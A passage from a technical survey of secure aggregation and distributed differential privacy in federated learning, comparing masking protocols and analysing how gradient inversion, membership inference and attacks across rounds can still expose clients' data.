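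Bonawitz and colleagues prove the general case by changing the real view into a simulated one through small steps that no efficient test can detect. They replace the keys between honest clients with random ones and the encrypted shares with encryptions of zero. Fewer than t colluding clients hold too few shares to recover any secret, so the proof can replace those shares with shares of zero too. It then replaces the pseudorandom generator's outputs with truly uniform values. The honest clients' uploads are now uniform except that their total is fixed, so the simulator no longer needs any individual input. If fewer than t clients upload, the round ends and the server learns nothing about the honest inputs. Clients that pool their views without the server learn nothing about anyone else's input, because the masked vectors go only to the server.

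The proof covers an honest-but-curious server that colludes with up to t − 1 clients, but the sum may then include very few honest inputs. The sum always contains at least t inputs, so with c colluders at least t − c of them are honest. With 1,000 clients and t = 667, the sum includes at least 334 honest inputs if 333 clients collude. If 666 clients collude and all 333 permitted dropouts are honest clients, only one honest input remains, and the server can recover it by subtracting the colluders' inputs from the sum.

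A malicious server could also send clients different lists of survivors to collect shares it should not have. In the variant of the protocol that guards against this, clients sign the list they receive and continue only after seeing t signatures on it. Honest clients sign one list and colluders may sign two, so the server can gather at most (1,000 − c) + 2c = 1,000 + c signatures, but it needs 2t to get two different lists accepted. This requirement limits the number of colluders to 333, for which t must be at least 667.

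### Two servers with one share each

With additive sharing between two servers, the second server removes the masks. Each phone sends one message and can then disconnect. A phone that drops out before uploading is missing from both totals, so neither server has to recover anything. But the servers must agree on which reports to count, because a share without its partner would turn the total into a random number.

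Each server's view consists of its shares, the other server's total and the records of who connected and when. As the simulation proof showed, the shares and the total reveal only the sum unless the two servers collude. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, by Apple researchers, also hides the connection records by sending reports through an anonymising network, so the servers don't learn which devices took part. It uses anonymous, rate-limited device credentials to keep out fake devices.

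Two-server sharing doesn't have to double the upload. A client can generate one share from a 128-bit seed, then send the seed to one server and the full-length second share to the other. At 32 bits per parameter, this cuts the upload for the 1.66-million-parameter model from 13.3 megabytes to 6.7 megabytes, not counting encryption and validity proofs. As with any mask generated from a seed, the full-length share then hides the client's values only from an attacker with limited computing power.

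In some deployments, organisations with different interests have run the two servers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google's exposure-notification system split usage statistics between a server run by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that issues Let's Encrypt web certificates, and one run by the US National Cancer Institute. In 2024, Mozilla and ISRG ran the two servers for a trial of advertising measurement in Firefox. The main obstacle is finding a suitable partner. *Distributed HDMM* uses a single server because one organisation usually collects the data, and it is hard to find another that verifiably doesn't collude with it.

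The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is standardising the two-server design. Draft 20 of *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 21 October 2026) specifies how clients upload encrypted shares and how the two servers check and combine them. Two of its five authors work at ISRG and two at Cloudflare. The working group has reached consensus on the text but has not yet sent it to the steering group that approves standards, a step it had planned for December 2023.

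A companion document, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), covers the cryptography. It specifies Prio3, a descendant of Prio that lets the servers detect an invalid measurement without reading it. The document was at draft 22 in August 2026. The specifications are close to final but still drafts, so implementations have to agree on a draft version.

### Quantisation, clipping and the modulus

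Uniform masks need a finite range. If client 1 added a mask between 0 and 999 without reducing modulo 1,000, the aggregator could tell from an upload of 1,050 that the client's count was at least 51. Modular arithmetic prevents this leak, but it works on whole numbers, so clients convert a model update to whole numbers in three steps.

1. They clip each value to a fixed interval, say −1 to 1.
2. They multiply by a scaling factor and round. With a factor of 32,767, the value −0.25 becomes −8,192, and the results range from −32,767 to 32,767.
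3. They represent a negative number by adding the modulus, so that −8,192 becomes R − 8,192.

The server reverses the last step on the sum, reading anything above R/2 as negative, and divides by the scaling factor. Rounding shifts each value, and the average over clients, by at most 0.000015. Clipping can cause larger errors, because an interval that is too narrow cuts off large updates. Widening the interval reduces this error but makes the steps coarser for the same number of bits.

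If each input can take R_U different values, n clients need a modulus of at least n(R_U − 1) + 1. For 1,000 clients with the quantised updates above, that is 65,534,001, just under 2^26, so the masked update takes 26 bits per parameter instead of 16. If clients multiply their updates by their number of examples for the weighted average, with a cap of 1,023 examples, each parameter takes about ten more bits.

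If the modulus is too small, the sum wraps around. If the 1,000 phones used a modulus of 2^16 = 65,536, a true sum of 40,000 would come out correctly, but a true sum of 70,000 would appear as 4,464. The server couldn't detect the error, because 4,464 is also a possible sum. In training, wrapping can turn a large positive step for a parameter into a large negative one. It reduces accuracy but not secrecy, since the masks are uniform for any modulus.

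If clients add noise, the modulus should be somewhat larger than the largest true sum, because noise can push the total outside the range of true sums. For example, if no true sum exceeds 100,000 and the modulus is 2^17 (131,072), the server can read a result of 130,772 as −300.

Practical systems leave a margin or check that inputs are in range. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies pairwise masks to brain-wave recordings, uses a modulus of 2^32. The implementation of *Distributed HDMM* stops with an error if a client's value falls outside the permitted range. This check catches a single oversized input, but not a sum that overflows when each input is in range.

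### The cost of pairwise masks

In the 2017 protocol, each of n clients sends or receives 7n − 4 keys and shares of 256 bits each, in addition to its masked vector. With 1,000 clients, a phone reporting one count would exchange 224 kilobytes of keys and shares to protect 17 bits, whereas two-server sharing needs 34 bits plus encryption and proofs.

The keys and shares add little to the transfer when vectors are long. For the 1.66-million-parameter model, they add 4% to the 5.4 megabytes that the parameters take at 26 bits each. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit values each would transfer 1.73 times as much data as without protection. Most of the increase comes from the wider modulus, which alone accounts for a factor of 1.625. With 16,384 clients and the same vector length, the factor is 3.62, because the keys and shares grow with the number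 of clients.

Computation is a bigger problem, particularly for the server when clients drop out. In their prototype, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries of 24 bits, each client computed for 1.7 seconds. The server took 4.9 seconds without dropouts, 181 seconds when 10% of clients dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did. For each lost client, the server must regenerate one full-length mask for every survivor. That makes 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks at 10% dropout and 300 × 700 = 210,000 at 30%, or about 2.3 times as many, which matches the increase in server time. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this step as the main obstacle to scaling.

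Clients can save work by exchanging masks with only some of the others. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020) choose each client's partners at random. With 1,000 clients, their formula gives roughly 20 kilobytes of keys and shares instead of 224. Bell and colleagues independently proposed a more regular pattern, known as SecAgg+, in which each client's number of partners grows logarithmically with the total number of clients. The network of partners must stay connected after dropouts. If it split into 20 separate groups of 50, the masks would cancel within each group and the server would learn 20 partial sums.

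To handle dropouts, *LightSecAgg* instead has each client encode its own mask into pieces and give one piece to every other client beforehand. The surviving clients add up the pieces they hold, and the server decodes the total mask from these sums in one step, regardless of how many clients have dropped out. However, clients must exchange data equal in length to the model before the round begins.

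### Protocols with a single upload

Newer protocols require only one upload from each client per aggregation, after an initial key exchange. A small committee of clients or helper machines handles the remaining steps. In OPA (One-shot Private Aggregation), by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, each client masks its update with a generator F for which F(k₁ + k₂) is almost equal to F(k₁) + F(k₂). Each client also splits its key k into shares for the committee. The committee members add up the shares they hold, and the server rebuilds only the sum of the keys. It then evaluates F once on that sum to compute the total mask.

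These protocols don't need a self-mask against late messages. The server learns only the sum of the keys of the clients on its list, so it cannot unmask an upload that arrives after the committee has answered. This holds only if each committee member answers once per round. If members answered for two lists that differ in one client, the server could subtract one sum from the other to get that client's key.

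#### DisAgg

In DisAgg, a protocol by Mehmood and colleagues, clients secret-share their updates among committee members, called Aggregators, without masking them first. To keep the shares short, a client packs ρ parameters into one polynomial together with t_c random values. Each Aggregator receives one point of every polynomial from every client, adds the points across clients and returns the totals. The server can recover the sum of the updates from the totals of any ρ + t_c Aggregators. Each point looks uniformly random to the Aggregator that receives it, and up to t_c Aggregators can pool their points without learning anything about an update.

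In a simulation with 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, a full iteration of DisAgg took 65 seconds, compared with 298 for OPA. These totals combine measured computing time with transfer time estimated from typical 5G speeds. The best committee size for DisAgg was 830, and each member spent 18.8 seconds computing, compared with 0.17 in OPA. With a million clients and a million parameters, each Aggregator would have to download over 12 gigabytes, which phone owners would not accept. A larger committee reduces this to about 269 megabytes and still gives a threefold speedup over OPA.

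#### NFSA

*NFSA* (Zhou, 2026) keeps OPA's masks but changes how the key shares reach the committee. In OPA, the server forwards an encrypted share from every client to every committee member, so each member's download grows with the number of clients. NFSA avoids this by applying two layers of secret sharing.

1. Before the first round, each client and each committee member, here called a decryptor, agree on a key through Diffie–Hellman.
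2. The client splits its mask key with Shamir's scheme, with one share s_m for each decryptor m.
3. It then splits s_m in two. One part is a pseudorandom number that decryptor m can generate by itself from their common key and the round number. The other part is the remainder, which the client sends to the server together with its masked update.
4. The server sends the decryptors the list of clients that uploaded. Each decryptor generates its numbers for those clients, adds them up and returns the total.
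5. The server adds the matching remainders, which gives it a Shamir share of the sum of all keys. With T such shares, it rebuilds the summed key and removes the total mask.

The decryptors receive no secret shares, so even all of them together learn nothing about an update. The server sees masked updates, remainders that look random, and the summed key. Zhou proves that the server learns only the sum even if it colludes with up to T − 1 decryptors, but the proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol. Zhou recommends OPA against malicious parties because it includes checks that NFSA lacks.

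The second innovation reduces the number of extra bits needed to handle the small errors in F. Adding n masks can shift the result by up to n, so clients scale up their values by a factor above n, which adds about ten bits per parameter for 1,000 clients. Zhou uses the Chinese remainder theorem to pack several parameters into one number so that they share those bits. For example, a client can pack 2 and 3 as 17, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7. Another client packs 1 and 2 as 16. The sum, 33, leaves remainders 3 and 5, the correct totals. Four 32-bit parameters then need about 138 bits instead of 168.

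With 100 clients, five decryptors and a model of 818,000 parameters, each decryptor transferred 0.19 megabytes in NFSA and 19.25 megabytes in OPA. A key share has 8,192 entries of 180 bits, or 184 kilobytes, so with 1,000 clients each OPA decryptor would handle about 185 megabytes, while the amount for NFSA would hardly change.

The table lists these results alongside the 2017 timings. The experiments used different hardware and software, so only rows that share a setting can be compared directly. The NFSA row shows results with four parameters packed at a time, and the OPA row shows the version without checks against malicious parties.

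| Protocol | Clients | Vector length | Uploads after key exchange | Client computing | Client traffic | Server computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 protocol | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 | 1.7 s | 0.52 MB | 4.9 s (181 s with 10% dropouts) |
| OPA | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 27.8 s | 6.9 s transfer | 211 s |
| DisAgg | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 6.2 s | 13.6 s transfer | 8.9 s |
| OPA | 100 | 818,000 | 1 | 26.2 s | 5.8 MB | 85.6 s |
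| NFSA | 100 | 818,000 | 1 | 6.5 s | 4.6 MB | 22.5 s |

These designs are still poorly suited to a single count. An NFSA client sends 184 kilobytes of remainders for each of five decryptors, about 0.9 megabytes in all, which is four times the overhead of the 2017 protocol with 1,000 clients.

Small committees also place trust in fewer clients. With 1,000 clients and t = 667, a server needs 667 colluding clients to break the 2017 protocol's masks. With five decryptors and a threshold of three, it needs three. DisAgg limits this risk by drawing its committee at random from all clients. It assumes that at most 10% of clients collude, and sizes the committee so that the chance of drawing too many colluders is below 2^−40. The server makes the draw, so this guarantee depends on its honesty. To guard against a dishonest server, Mehmood and colleagues require a public source of randomness that all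 parties can check.

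## What a single update and an exact sum reveal about one client

Masks and shares stop the server from reading any single message. How much this helps a client depends on what the message would have revealed and on what the sum still reveals. If a client sends a crash count, the message is itself the private number, but if it sends a model update, the server has to infer the training data from it.

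### Gradient inversion

For a simple model, the aggregator can recover a patient's record exactly. Suppose a hospital trains a model that predicts a risk score as w·x + b, where x holds a patient's age and number of earlier admissions. If r is the prediction minus the true score and the error is r²/2, the gradient is r·x for the weights w and r for the constant b. For one patient aged 63 with two admissions and r = −0.5, the hospital sends (−31.5, −1.0) and −0.5. The aggregator divides the first part by the second and gets (63, 2), the patient's age and number of admissions.

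Adding a second patient, aged 41 with no admissions and r = 0.3, makes the gradients sum to (−19.2, −1.0) and −0.2. Dividing (−19.2, −1.0) by −0.2 gives an age of 96 and five admissions, which matches neither patient.

Deep networks rarely allow such a shortcut, so the attacker searches instead. *Gradient inversion* looks for data that would have produced the observed gradient. The server knows the model w and the error function ℓ. Given an observed gradient g, it looks for the input x and label y that minimise

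D(∇ℓ(w; x, y), g),

where D is a measure of distance. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, set out the procedure for one client's update:

1. If the client sent new parameters w′ instead of a gradient, the attacker estimates the gradient as (w − w′)/η, where η is the client's step size. This is exact for one training step and approximate for several.
2. The attacker infers the label from the last layer. For a classifier trained on a single example, the gradient is typically negative only at the output for the correct class.
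3. It starts with random noise in place of the image and computes the gradient that this image would produce.
4. It changes the image slightly in the direction that brings the two gradients closer, and repeats this until the distance stops falling.

According to Valadi and colleagues, the core of the method has hardly changed since it was introduced in 2019. Later attacks mostly compare the directions of the two gradients instead of measuring their difference, and add a penalty that favours smooth images.

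Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, can give the server extra information about a client's data. It rescales values using the mean and variance of the current batch, and clients may share running averages of these statistics. By default, the new average is 90% old average and 10% current batch. The server sent out the old average, so it can recover the batch mean as 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old. For example, if the average rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch mean was 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used this method to strengthen earlier attacks before testing them on modern networks.

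### When reconstruction succeeds

Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker favourable conditions, with one training step, known labels and, in most tests, a single image. The table shows their results for standard image classifiers on 224 × 224 pixel photographs, scored by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. Because this score only weakly separates good reconstructions from bad ones, they also judged the images by eye.

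| Model | Images in the batch | Similarity | Visible in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 1 | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| Swin-T | 2 | 0.108 | Almost only noise |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 0.343 | Traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 1 | 0.338 | Traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 1 | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

Attacks also failed to reconstruct images from the updates of three object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, when clients trained them in the usual way. Attacks recovered a faint outline from one of the three, YOLOv8-nano, but only when clients computed updates with fixed normalisation statistics, which is not how people train it.

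To find out why the attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each step, they compared the correct move with ten random moves of the same size. For the three detectors under normal training, the best random move reduced the gradient distance more than the correct move about 90% of the time, so gradient distance cannot guide a search from noise to the true image. Attacks on two of the resistant classifiers failed for a different reason. In tests on small images, the correct move was almost always the best, but the attack still ended far from the target, probably because many different images produce nearly the same gradient.

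Privacy was much worse on 32 × 32 pixel images. When Swin-T and SwinV2-T were adapted to that size, the attacker could reconstruct the picture accurately from any starting point. With ResNet18, an older network, the attacker recovered recognisable images from batches of 16 in one version but not in another, although the versions differ only in the order of operations inside each block.

Valadi and colleagues report that three reviews published in 2025 also found gradient inversion much harder in realistic settings than early demonstrations implied. They tested one target image per setting, chosen because it was vulnerable. They also note that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions, which resemble the configurations that leaked. A hospital consortium training a small network therefore can't assume it is safe because attacks failed on large photographs.

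Other attacks remain possible when reconstruction fails. *Membership inference* tests only whether a known record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cancer model, where membership may reveal that a person has cancer. *Property inference* tests whether a client's data has some feature, such as including photographs of people of a particular ethnic group.

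### What summing removes

Adding updates together makes both kinds of attack harder. In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) ran gradient inversion on the sum of clients' gradients, with one small image per client. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. The best reconstruction scored 36.5 for a single client, 18.8 for two clients, 13.9 for four and 6.1 for 32.

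*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) measures membership inference on gene-activity data from 261 blood donors. Each site summarises its donors as a small set of shared patterns, and a coordinator merges the summaries. The attacker holds a donor's data and checks how well the patterns fit it, since they tend to fit the donors who helped to form them better than they fit other people.

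The success measure is the *AUC*, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. The attacker reached 0.906 with each site's summary and 0.609 with only the merged result, which is what secure aggregation would reveal. Single-site leakage was worst for small sites, with an AUC of 0.98 at 20 donors per site and 0.61 at 130. Faes and colleagues simulated the aggregation instead of running a cryptographic protocol, and caution that 0.609 is the result of one standard attack, not an upper limit.

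Secure aggregation doesn't hide information contained in the combined result. In the same study, donors' scores on the merged patterns predicted their self-reported ancestry with an AUC of 0.81, because the main pattern varies with ancestry in that group.

### Why an exact sum gives no differential privacy

Suppose the 1,000 phones report a sum of 40,000, and the aggregator subtracts the 999 counts it knows to get the last phone's 37. To apply the definition of differential privacy, let E be the single outcome "the sum is 40,000". With a count of 37, E has probability 1. With a count of 38 and everything else the same, E has probability 0. The definition then requires

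1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ,

so δ must be at least 1, however large ε is. A guarantee with δ = 1 permits any leak at all.

The aggregator can learn one phone's count without knowing the other 999. Suppose it requests the sum for the same month twice, and one phone is offline the second time. If the sums are 40,000 and 39,963, the missing phone's count is 37. An honest-but-curious aggregator may come across such a pair by accident because it keeps its records.

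Sums over overlapping groups can be just as revealing. Suppose a server learns that 12 phones in a town crashed at least once, and that 12 phones in the same town with the latest operating system crashed at least once. The server can then infer that no phone there with an older system crashed.

*DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) automates this kind of reasoning. Its attacker knows every attribute of a target except a single sensitive one, and knows that no one else in the data has the same combination of known attributes.

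The attack turns each published count into an equation. A solver finds a dataset that satisfies all the equations, and the attacker notes the target's sensitive value in it. The attacker then excludes that value and runs the solver again. If no dataset fits, the value is certain. Otherwise, a statistical step picks the most likely of the remaining values.

In tests on US Census data, the attack correctly identified 14% of the cases it was looking for at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Guessing without the counts would identify 0.1%. Mao and colleagues had assigned the sensitive values at random, so the attacker couldn't have predicted them from the other attributes. They released fewer counts than there were people in the data, so even a modest number of exact counts can expose some individuals.

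### The other clients as noise

If the aggregator doesn't know the other counts, its uncertainty about them can be measured in the same way as deliberate noise. If the other 999 counts are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, their sum has a standard deviation of 29.2 × √999 = 922. Changing one phone's count from 0 to 100 shifts the total by 100, so μ is 100/922 = 0.11. This corresponds to an ε of about 0.43 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is less leakage than the Gaussian mechanism allows with noise of standard deviation 422. This protection doesn't make the total less accurate, but it disappears if the aggregator learns the other counts.

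It also weakens quickly when clients send more than one number. Suppose each phone reports crash counts for d apps, and the aggregator wants to know whether one phone's counts are all 0 or all 100. Each app gives the aggregator another independent clue, so μ grows with the square root of d.

| Apps per phone | μ | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 11% |
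| 1,000 | 3.4 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | over 99.9% |

The easiest two lists of counts to tell apart are one of all 0s and one of all 100s. If the two lists are drawn at random, the aggregator needs about six times as many apps to reach the same certainty.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, applied this idea to model updates. They derive a simple rule for d parameters and n other clients. If parameters have a typical size of at most r, the length of an update is at most r√d, so two possible updates can lie 2r√d apart. The other clients' updates contribute a total variance of at most n·r²·d, spread over d directions. In at least one direction, therefore, their combined standard deviation is at most r√n. A pair of updates that differ in that direction has

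μ ≥ 2r√d / (r√n) = 2√(d/n).

To hide an update well, the sum would have to include many more clients than the model has parameters. For the 1.66-million-parameter model and 1,000 clients, the formula gives a μ of at least 82. Splitting the model into smaller pieces doesn't help, because the leakage from the pieces adds up.

The rule assumes that a client could send any update up to the maximum length, which real training doesn't produce. Ngo and colleagues therefore also ran the attack on real training updates:

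1. The server simulates 25,000 client updates with data similar to the clients' and estimates their average and how the parameters vary together.
2. From simulated updates, it picks the two that are hardest to hide in the sum.
3. One client submits one of the two. The server sees the exact sum of all updates in the first training round.
4. It treats the other clients' total as a bell curve with the estimated average and spread, and decides which of the two candidates fits better.

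The tests used small single-layer models on census income records (210 parameters) and handwritten digits (7,850 parameters), with 60 to 90 clients per round and 5,000 trials per starting model. On the census records, the false positive and false negative rates could both be as low as 0.5% at the same time. That corresponds to a μ of about 5.2, compared with 0.237 for the 1,000 phones with noise of 422. The error rates were lower still for the larger model. Going from 60 to 90 clients made little difference.

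Ngo and colleagues also converted the error rates into a lower limit on ε. Even at ε = 7, the sum would satisfy differential privacy only with a δ above 0.1. The true ε may be much larger, because 5,000 trials can't demonstrate an ε above about 7.2 even if the attacker never errs.

The attack is passive and needs only one round, and most of its assumptions favour privacy. It treats the clients' updates as independent, and any dependence would reveal more. It ignores small rounding errors, which could hide a little. But the attacker chooses between two complete updates that it already has, selected because they are easy to distinguish. Detecting whether one patient's record was in a client's data is harder, because a single record changes the update much less. The experiments show that a sum over 90 clients can fail to hide a whole update, but they don't measure the risk to a typical record.

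### Separating clients over many rounds

Over many rounds, the aggregator sees several sums that include the same client. Suppose only two of the three phones with counts 37, 82 and 5 take part in each round.

- Phones 1 and 2 report a sum of 119.
- Phones 1 and 3 report a sum of 42.
- Phones 2 and 3 report a sum of 87.

Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 74, which is twice phone 1's count, so that count is 37. Subtracting 37 from each of the first two sums gives the other two counts. The aggregator can do this even though each sum covered two phones and the aggregation protocol worked correctly.

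With more clients, each round's sum gives the server one equation in the participants' updates. Solving for every client's update generally takes at least as many rounds as there are clients. During training, a client's update changes from round to round, so the equations hold only approximately. The server can instead use linear regression to estimate each client's average update.

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, consider a server that has some data similar to the clients' and tries to identify which clients trained on a particular image. Estimating every parameter of every client's update lets small errors accumulate, so they use a more efficient approach that first reduces each update to one number.

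1. In each round, it simulates updates with and without the image, and learns a weighted sum of the parameters that separates the two cases. The value of this weighted sum is the update's score.
2. It applies the same weights to the aggregated update. Because the score is linear, the score of the sum is the sum of the participants' scores.
3. Over many rounds, it uses regression to estimate each client's average score.
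4. It finds the set of clients that best explains all the scores, taking into account how well the scores separated the two cases in each round.

In Kerkouche and colleagues' experiments, ten of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 had the target image. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of clients holding the image who are found. Accusing every client would score 0.18. Their method peaked at 0.79 in one membership test and 0.86 in another. The simpler approach of separating whole updates briefly reached 0.83 in the first test but soon dropped.

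The new method generally needed about 100 rounds, twice the number of clients, to reach its full accuracy. It was less accurate with more clients or more data per client, since one image then has less effect on the update. The server can also use the method to identify clients that deliberately damage the model.

The method requires the server to know who took part in each round. In the 2017 protocol, the server has this information because it announces the list of clients that have uploaded. Lam and colleagues showed that hiding the list may not be enough. Federated learning systems often record how often each device trains, to avoid draining its battery. From these records, the server may know that a phone took part three times in rounds 1–5 and twice in rounds 6–10, but not in which rounds.

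Lam and colleagues write the sums over all rounds as G = P·X. Each row of G is one round's sum, each row of X is one client's update, and P has a 1 where a client took part in a round and a 0 elsewhere. Each client's column of P must be a combination of the columns of G, so for each client they search for a column of zeros and ones that meets this condition and agrees with the participation statistics. They then solve for X using P.

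In simulations with identical updates in every round, the method recovered the exact participation records of up to 1,024 clients. With 100 clients and realistic updates from a small image model, 200 rounds were enough to recover the records completely in most settings. Gradient inversion then scored 18.6 decibels on the separated updates, compared with 13.3 on a sum over ten clients. An attack for detecting photographs of people of a particular race also stayed accurate on the separated updates, but became less accurate on sums as clients were added.

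In their main experiments, Lam and colleagues let the server keep the model fixed between rounds, so that each client's update stays similar. A server that follows the protocol can't do this. Kerkouche and colleagues, however, assumed normal training, and in their test the approach of Lam and colleagues was the simpler method that briefly reached 0.83. A server that alters the model can do far more, as Pasquini and colleagues showed by isolating a client in a single round.

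### Why average leakage can still be small

In 2022, Elkordy and colleagues reached a more reassuring result about average leakage. They gave an upper bound on the mutual information between one client's update and the sum, and the bound shrinks as more clients take part. Ngo and colleagues object that the bound contains terms nobody can compute in practice.

One can work out the effect exactly in a simple case. Suppose N clients each hold one number, drawn independently from the same bell curve with variance σ². The sum has variance Nσ². For someone who knows one client's number, the remaining variance is (N − 1)σ². The information that the sum carries about that client is half the logarithm of the ratio:

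I = ½ · log₂(N / (N − 1)) ≈ 0.72/N bits.

With 1,000 clients, this gives 0.0007 bits, the same as for the uniform crash counts, and with 2,000 clients it gives half that. If each client holds d numbers, the total is d times as much, even if the numbers are correlated, as long as d counts only the independent directions in which updates vary.

The formula also shows why attacks can succeed even when the average leakage per parameter is small, since the attacker combines the leakage from all parameters. In the census experiment by Ngo and colleagues, d was 210 and N was 60, which would give 0.012 bits per parameter but 2.5 bits in total. Choosing between two equally likely candidates takes one bit. For the 1.66-million-parameter model and 1,000 clients, the total would be about 1,200 bits.

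Mutual information is an average over all the updates a client might send, while Ngo and colleagues choose the pair that is easiest to tell apart. The calculation assumes that the clients' numbers are independent, that the attacker knows nothing about the other clients, and that it sees only one round. If the server can subtract 990 of the 1,000 updates, the remaining sum combines the updates of only ten clients.

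For a model update, a bound that falls as 1/N helps only when there are many more clients than directions in which updates vary.

### Limiting how often clients take part

Attacks over many rounds work because the set of participants changes, so one defence is to control that set. If each phone reports only once, no two rounds share a phone and the server can't combine sums to isolate one. Ten rounds of 100 phones then yield ten totals, each from different phones. Allowing even two reports per phone removes this guarantee, as in the three-phone example, where each phone took part exactly twice.

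If all clients take part in every round, the server always gets the total for the same group, and no combination of totals separates its members. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes this effect for a group of pharmaceutical companies. A malicious participant may discover that one of the companies trained on a particular sample, but it can't tell which one if all of them take part in every round. A single absence can break this protection, since the server can compare the totals with and without the missing client.

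Fixed groups are a compromise between privacy and availability. If the 1,000 phones form 20 groups of 50, and each group takes part either completely or not at all, the server can work out at most each group's total. But if each phone is online 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 members of a group are online together only 0.5% of the time. Groups of five would be complete 59% of the time, but each phone's update would be combined with only four others.

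Large phone networks get some protection without special rules, because separating the updates of a million phones would take at least a million rounds and most phones rarely take part. A consortium of 50 hospitals that trains for 300 rounds is much more exposed, as experiments by Kerkouche and colleagues show. Lam and colleagues suggest collecting fewer device statistics or adding noise to them, though either change would make the system harder to manage.

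The attack by Ngo and colleagues needs only one round, so none of these limits affects it. To limit what a single sum reveals, clients have to add calibrated noise that remains in the sum.

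## Noise that stays in the sum

The total from the 1,000 phones needs noise with a standard deviation of 422 to reach ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. In distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a small part of that noise to its count before masking it. The masks cancel in the sum but the noise remains, so the server sees only a noisy total.

### Each client's part of the noise

If n clients contribute equally to a total noise with standard deviation σ, each needs noise with standard deviation s = σ/√n, which gives the 13.3 per phone from the earlier comparison. A phone with a count of 37 might draw −9 and then mask the result, 28. If the draws add up to 310, the server gets 40,310 instead of 40,000.

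This works only if all 1,000 parts reach the sum and stay secret. If a phone drops out, its noise is missing from the sum, and the server can subtract the noise of any phone that colludes with it. If h honest phones contribute to the sum, the noise that protects them has standard deviation s√h. To keep the guarantee, each phone needs s = σ/√h.

The table gives the noise each phone needs for ε = 1 in four cases, and the ε that results if each phone adds only 13.3. The last case is the worst that the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues allows with a threshold of 667.

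| Phones lost | Honest phones in the sum | Noise per phone for ε = 1 | Noise in the sum if no phone is lost | ε if each phone adds only 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 13.3 | 422 | 1.00 |
| 100 drop out | 900 | 14.1 | 445 | 1.06 |
| 333 collude | 667 | 16.3 | 517 | 1.25 |
| 333 drop out and 333 collude | 334 | 23.1 | 730 | 1.81 |

Adding enough noise for the worst case raises the error from 1% to 1.8% of a sum of 40,000, even in months when every phone stays online and none colludes. Without the extra noise, ε rises slowly at first as phones drop out or collude, because the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of phones left. Kairouz and colleagues found the same gradual loss of privacy when they simulated dropouts.

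The server can also replace the missing noise after a dropout. If 100 phones drop out, the missing noise has a standard deviation of 13.3 × √100 = 133, and the server can add fresh noise with the same standard deviation before it publishes the total. This restores the guarantee against outside analysts, who see only the published total, but not against the server, which knows what noise it added.

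Because nobody knows in advance which clients will drop out or collude, Hong, Lin and Duan (2024), in *Lightweight Federated Learning with Differential Privacy and Straggler Resilience*, set the noise from upper limits on how many might do each. If a fraction θ of the clients may collude, each client's noise variance must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − θ), or 1.5 when θ is a third. The formula printed in *Distributed HDMM* instead multiplies the variance by θ, which would cut it to a third in the same example, although the accompanying text says that θ is there to scale the noise up.

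### Why the noise has to be a whole number

Uniform masks work on whole numbers modulo an integer, so a phone can't mask a noisy value such as 37 + 4.62 = 41.62. It could round the value to 42 first, but then the standard proof for the Gaussian mechanism no longer applies. That proof covers the exact total plus Gaussian noise, and anything one can compute from that result. The server would instead receive the total of 1,000 separately rounded values, which nobody can compute from the unrounded total.

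Clients therefore draw whole-number noise from the start. The *discrete Gaussian* is a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, where the probability of drawing x is proportional to exp(−x²/2s²). With s = 13.3, a phone draws 0 about 3% of the time and 13 about 1.9% of the time. *Concentrated differential privacy* is a variant of differential privacy whose parameter adds up over rounds. Under this definition, adding one draw from a discrete Gaussian with parameter σ to a whole-number total gives the same guarantee as adding continuous Gaussian noise with the same σ. The privacy parameter is Δ²/2σ², or 0.028 for the phones.

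Converting 0.028 back to ε somewhat overstates it. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the simple formula in *Distributed HDMM* gives ε = 1.27, and the tighter one that Kairouz and colleagues use gives 1.08. The exact value for Gaussian noise of 422 is 1.00. The reported ε can therefore differ between two systems with identical noise.

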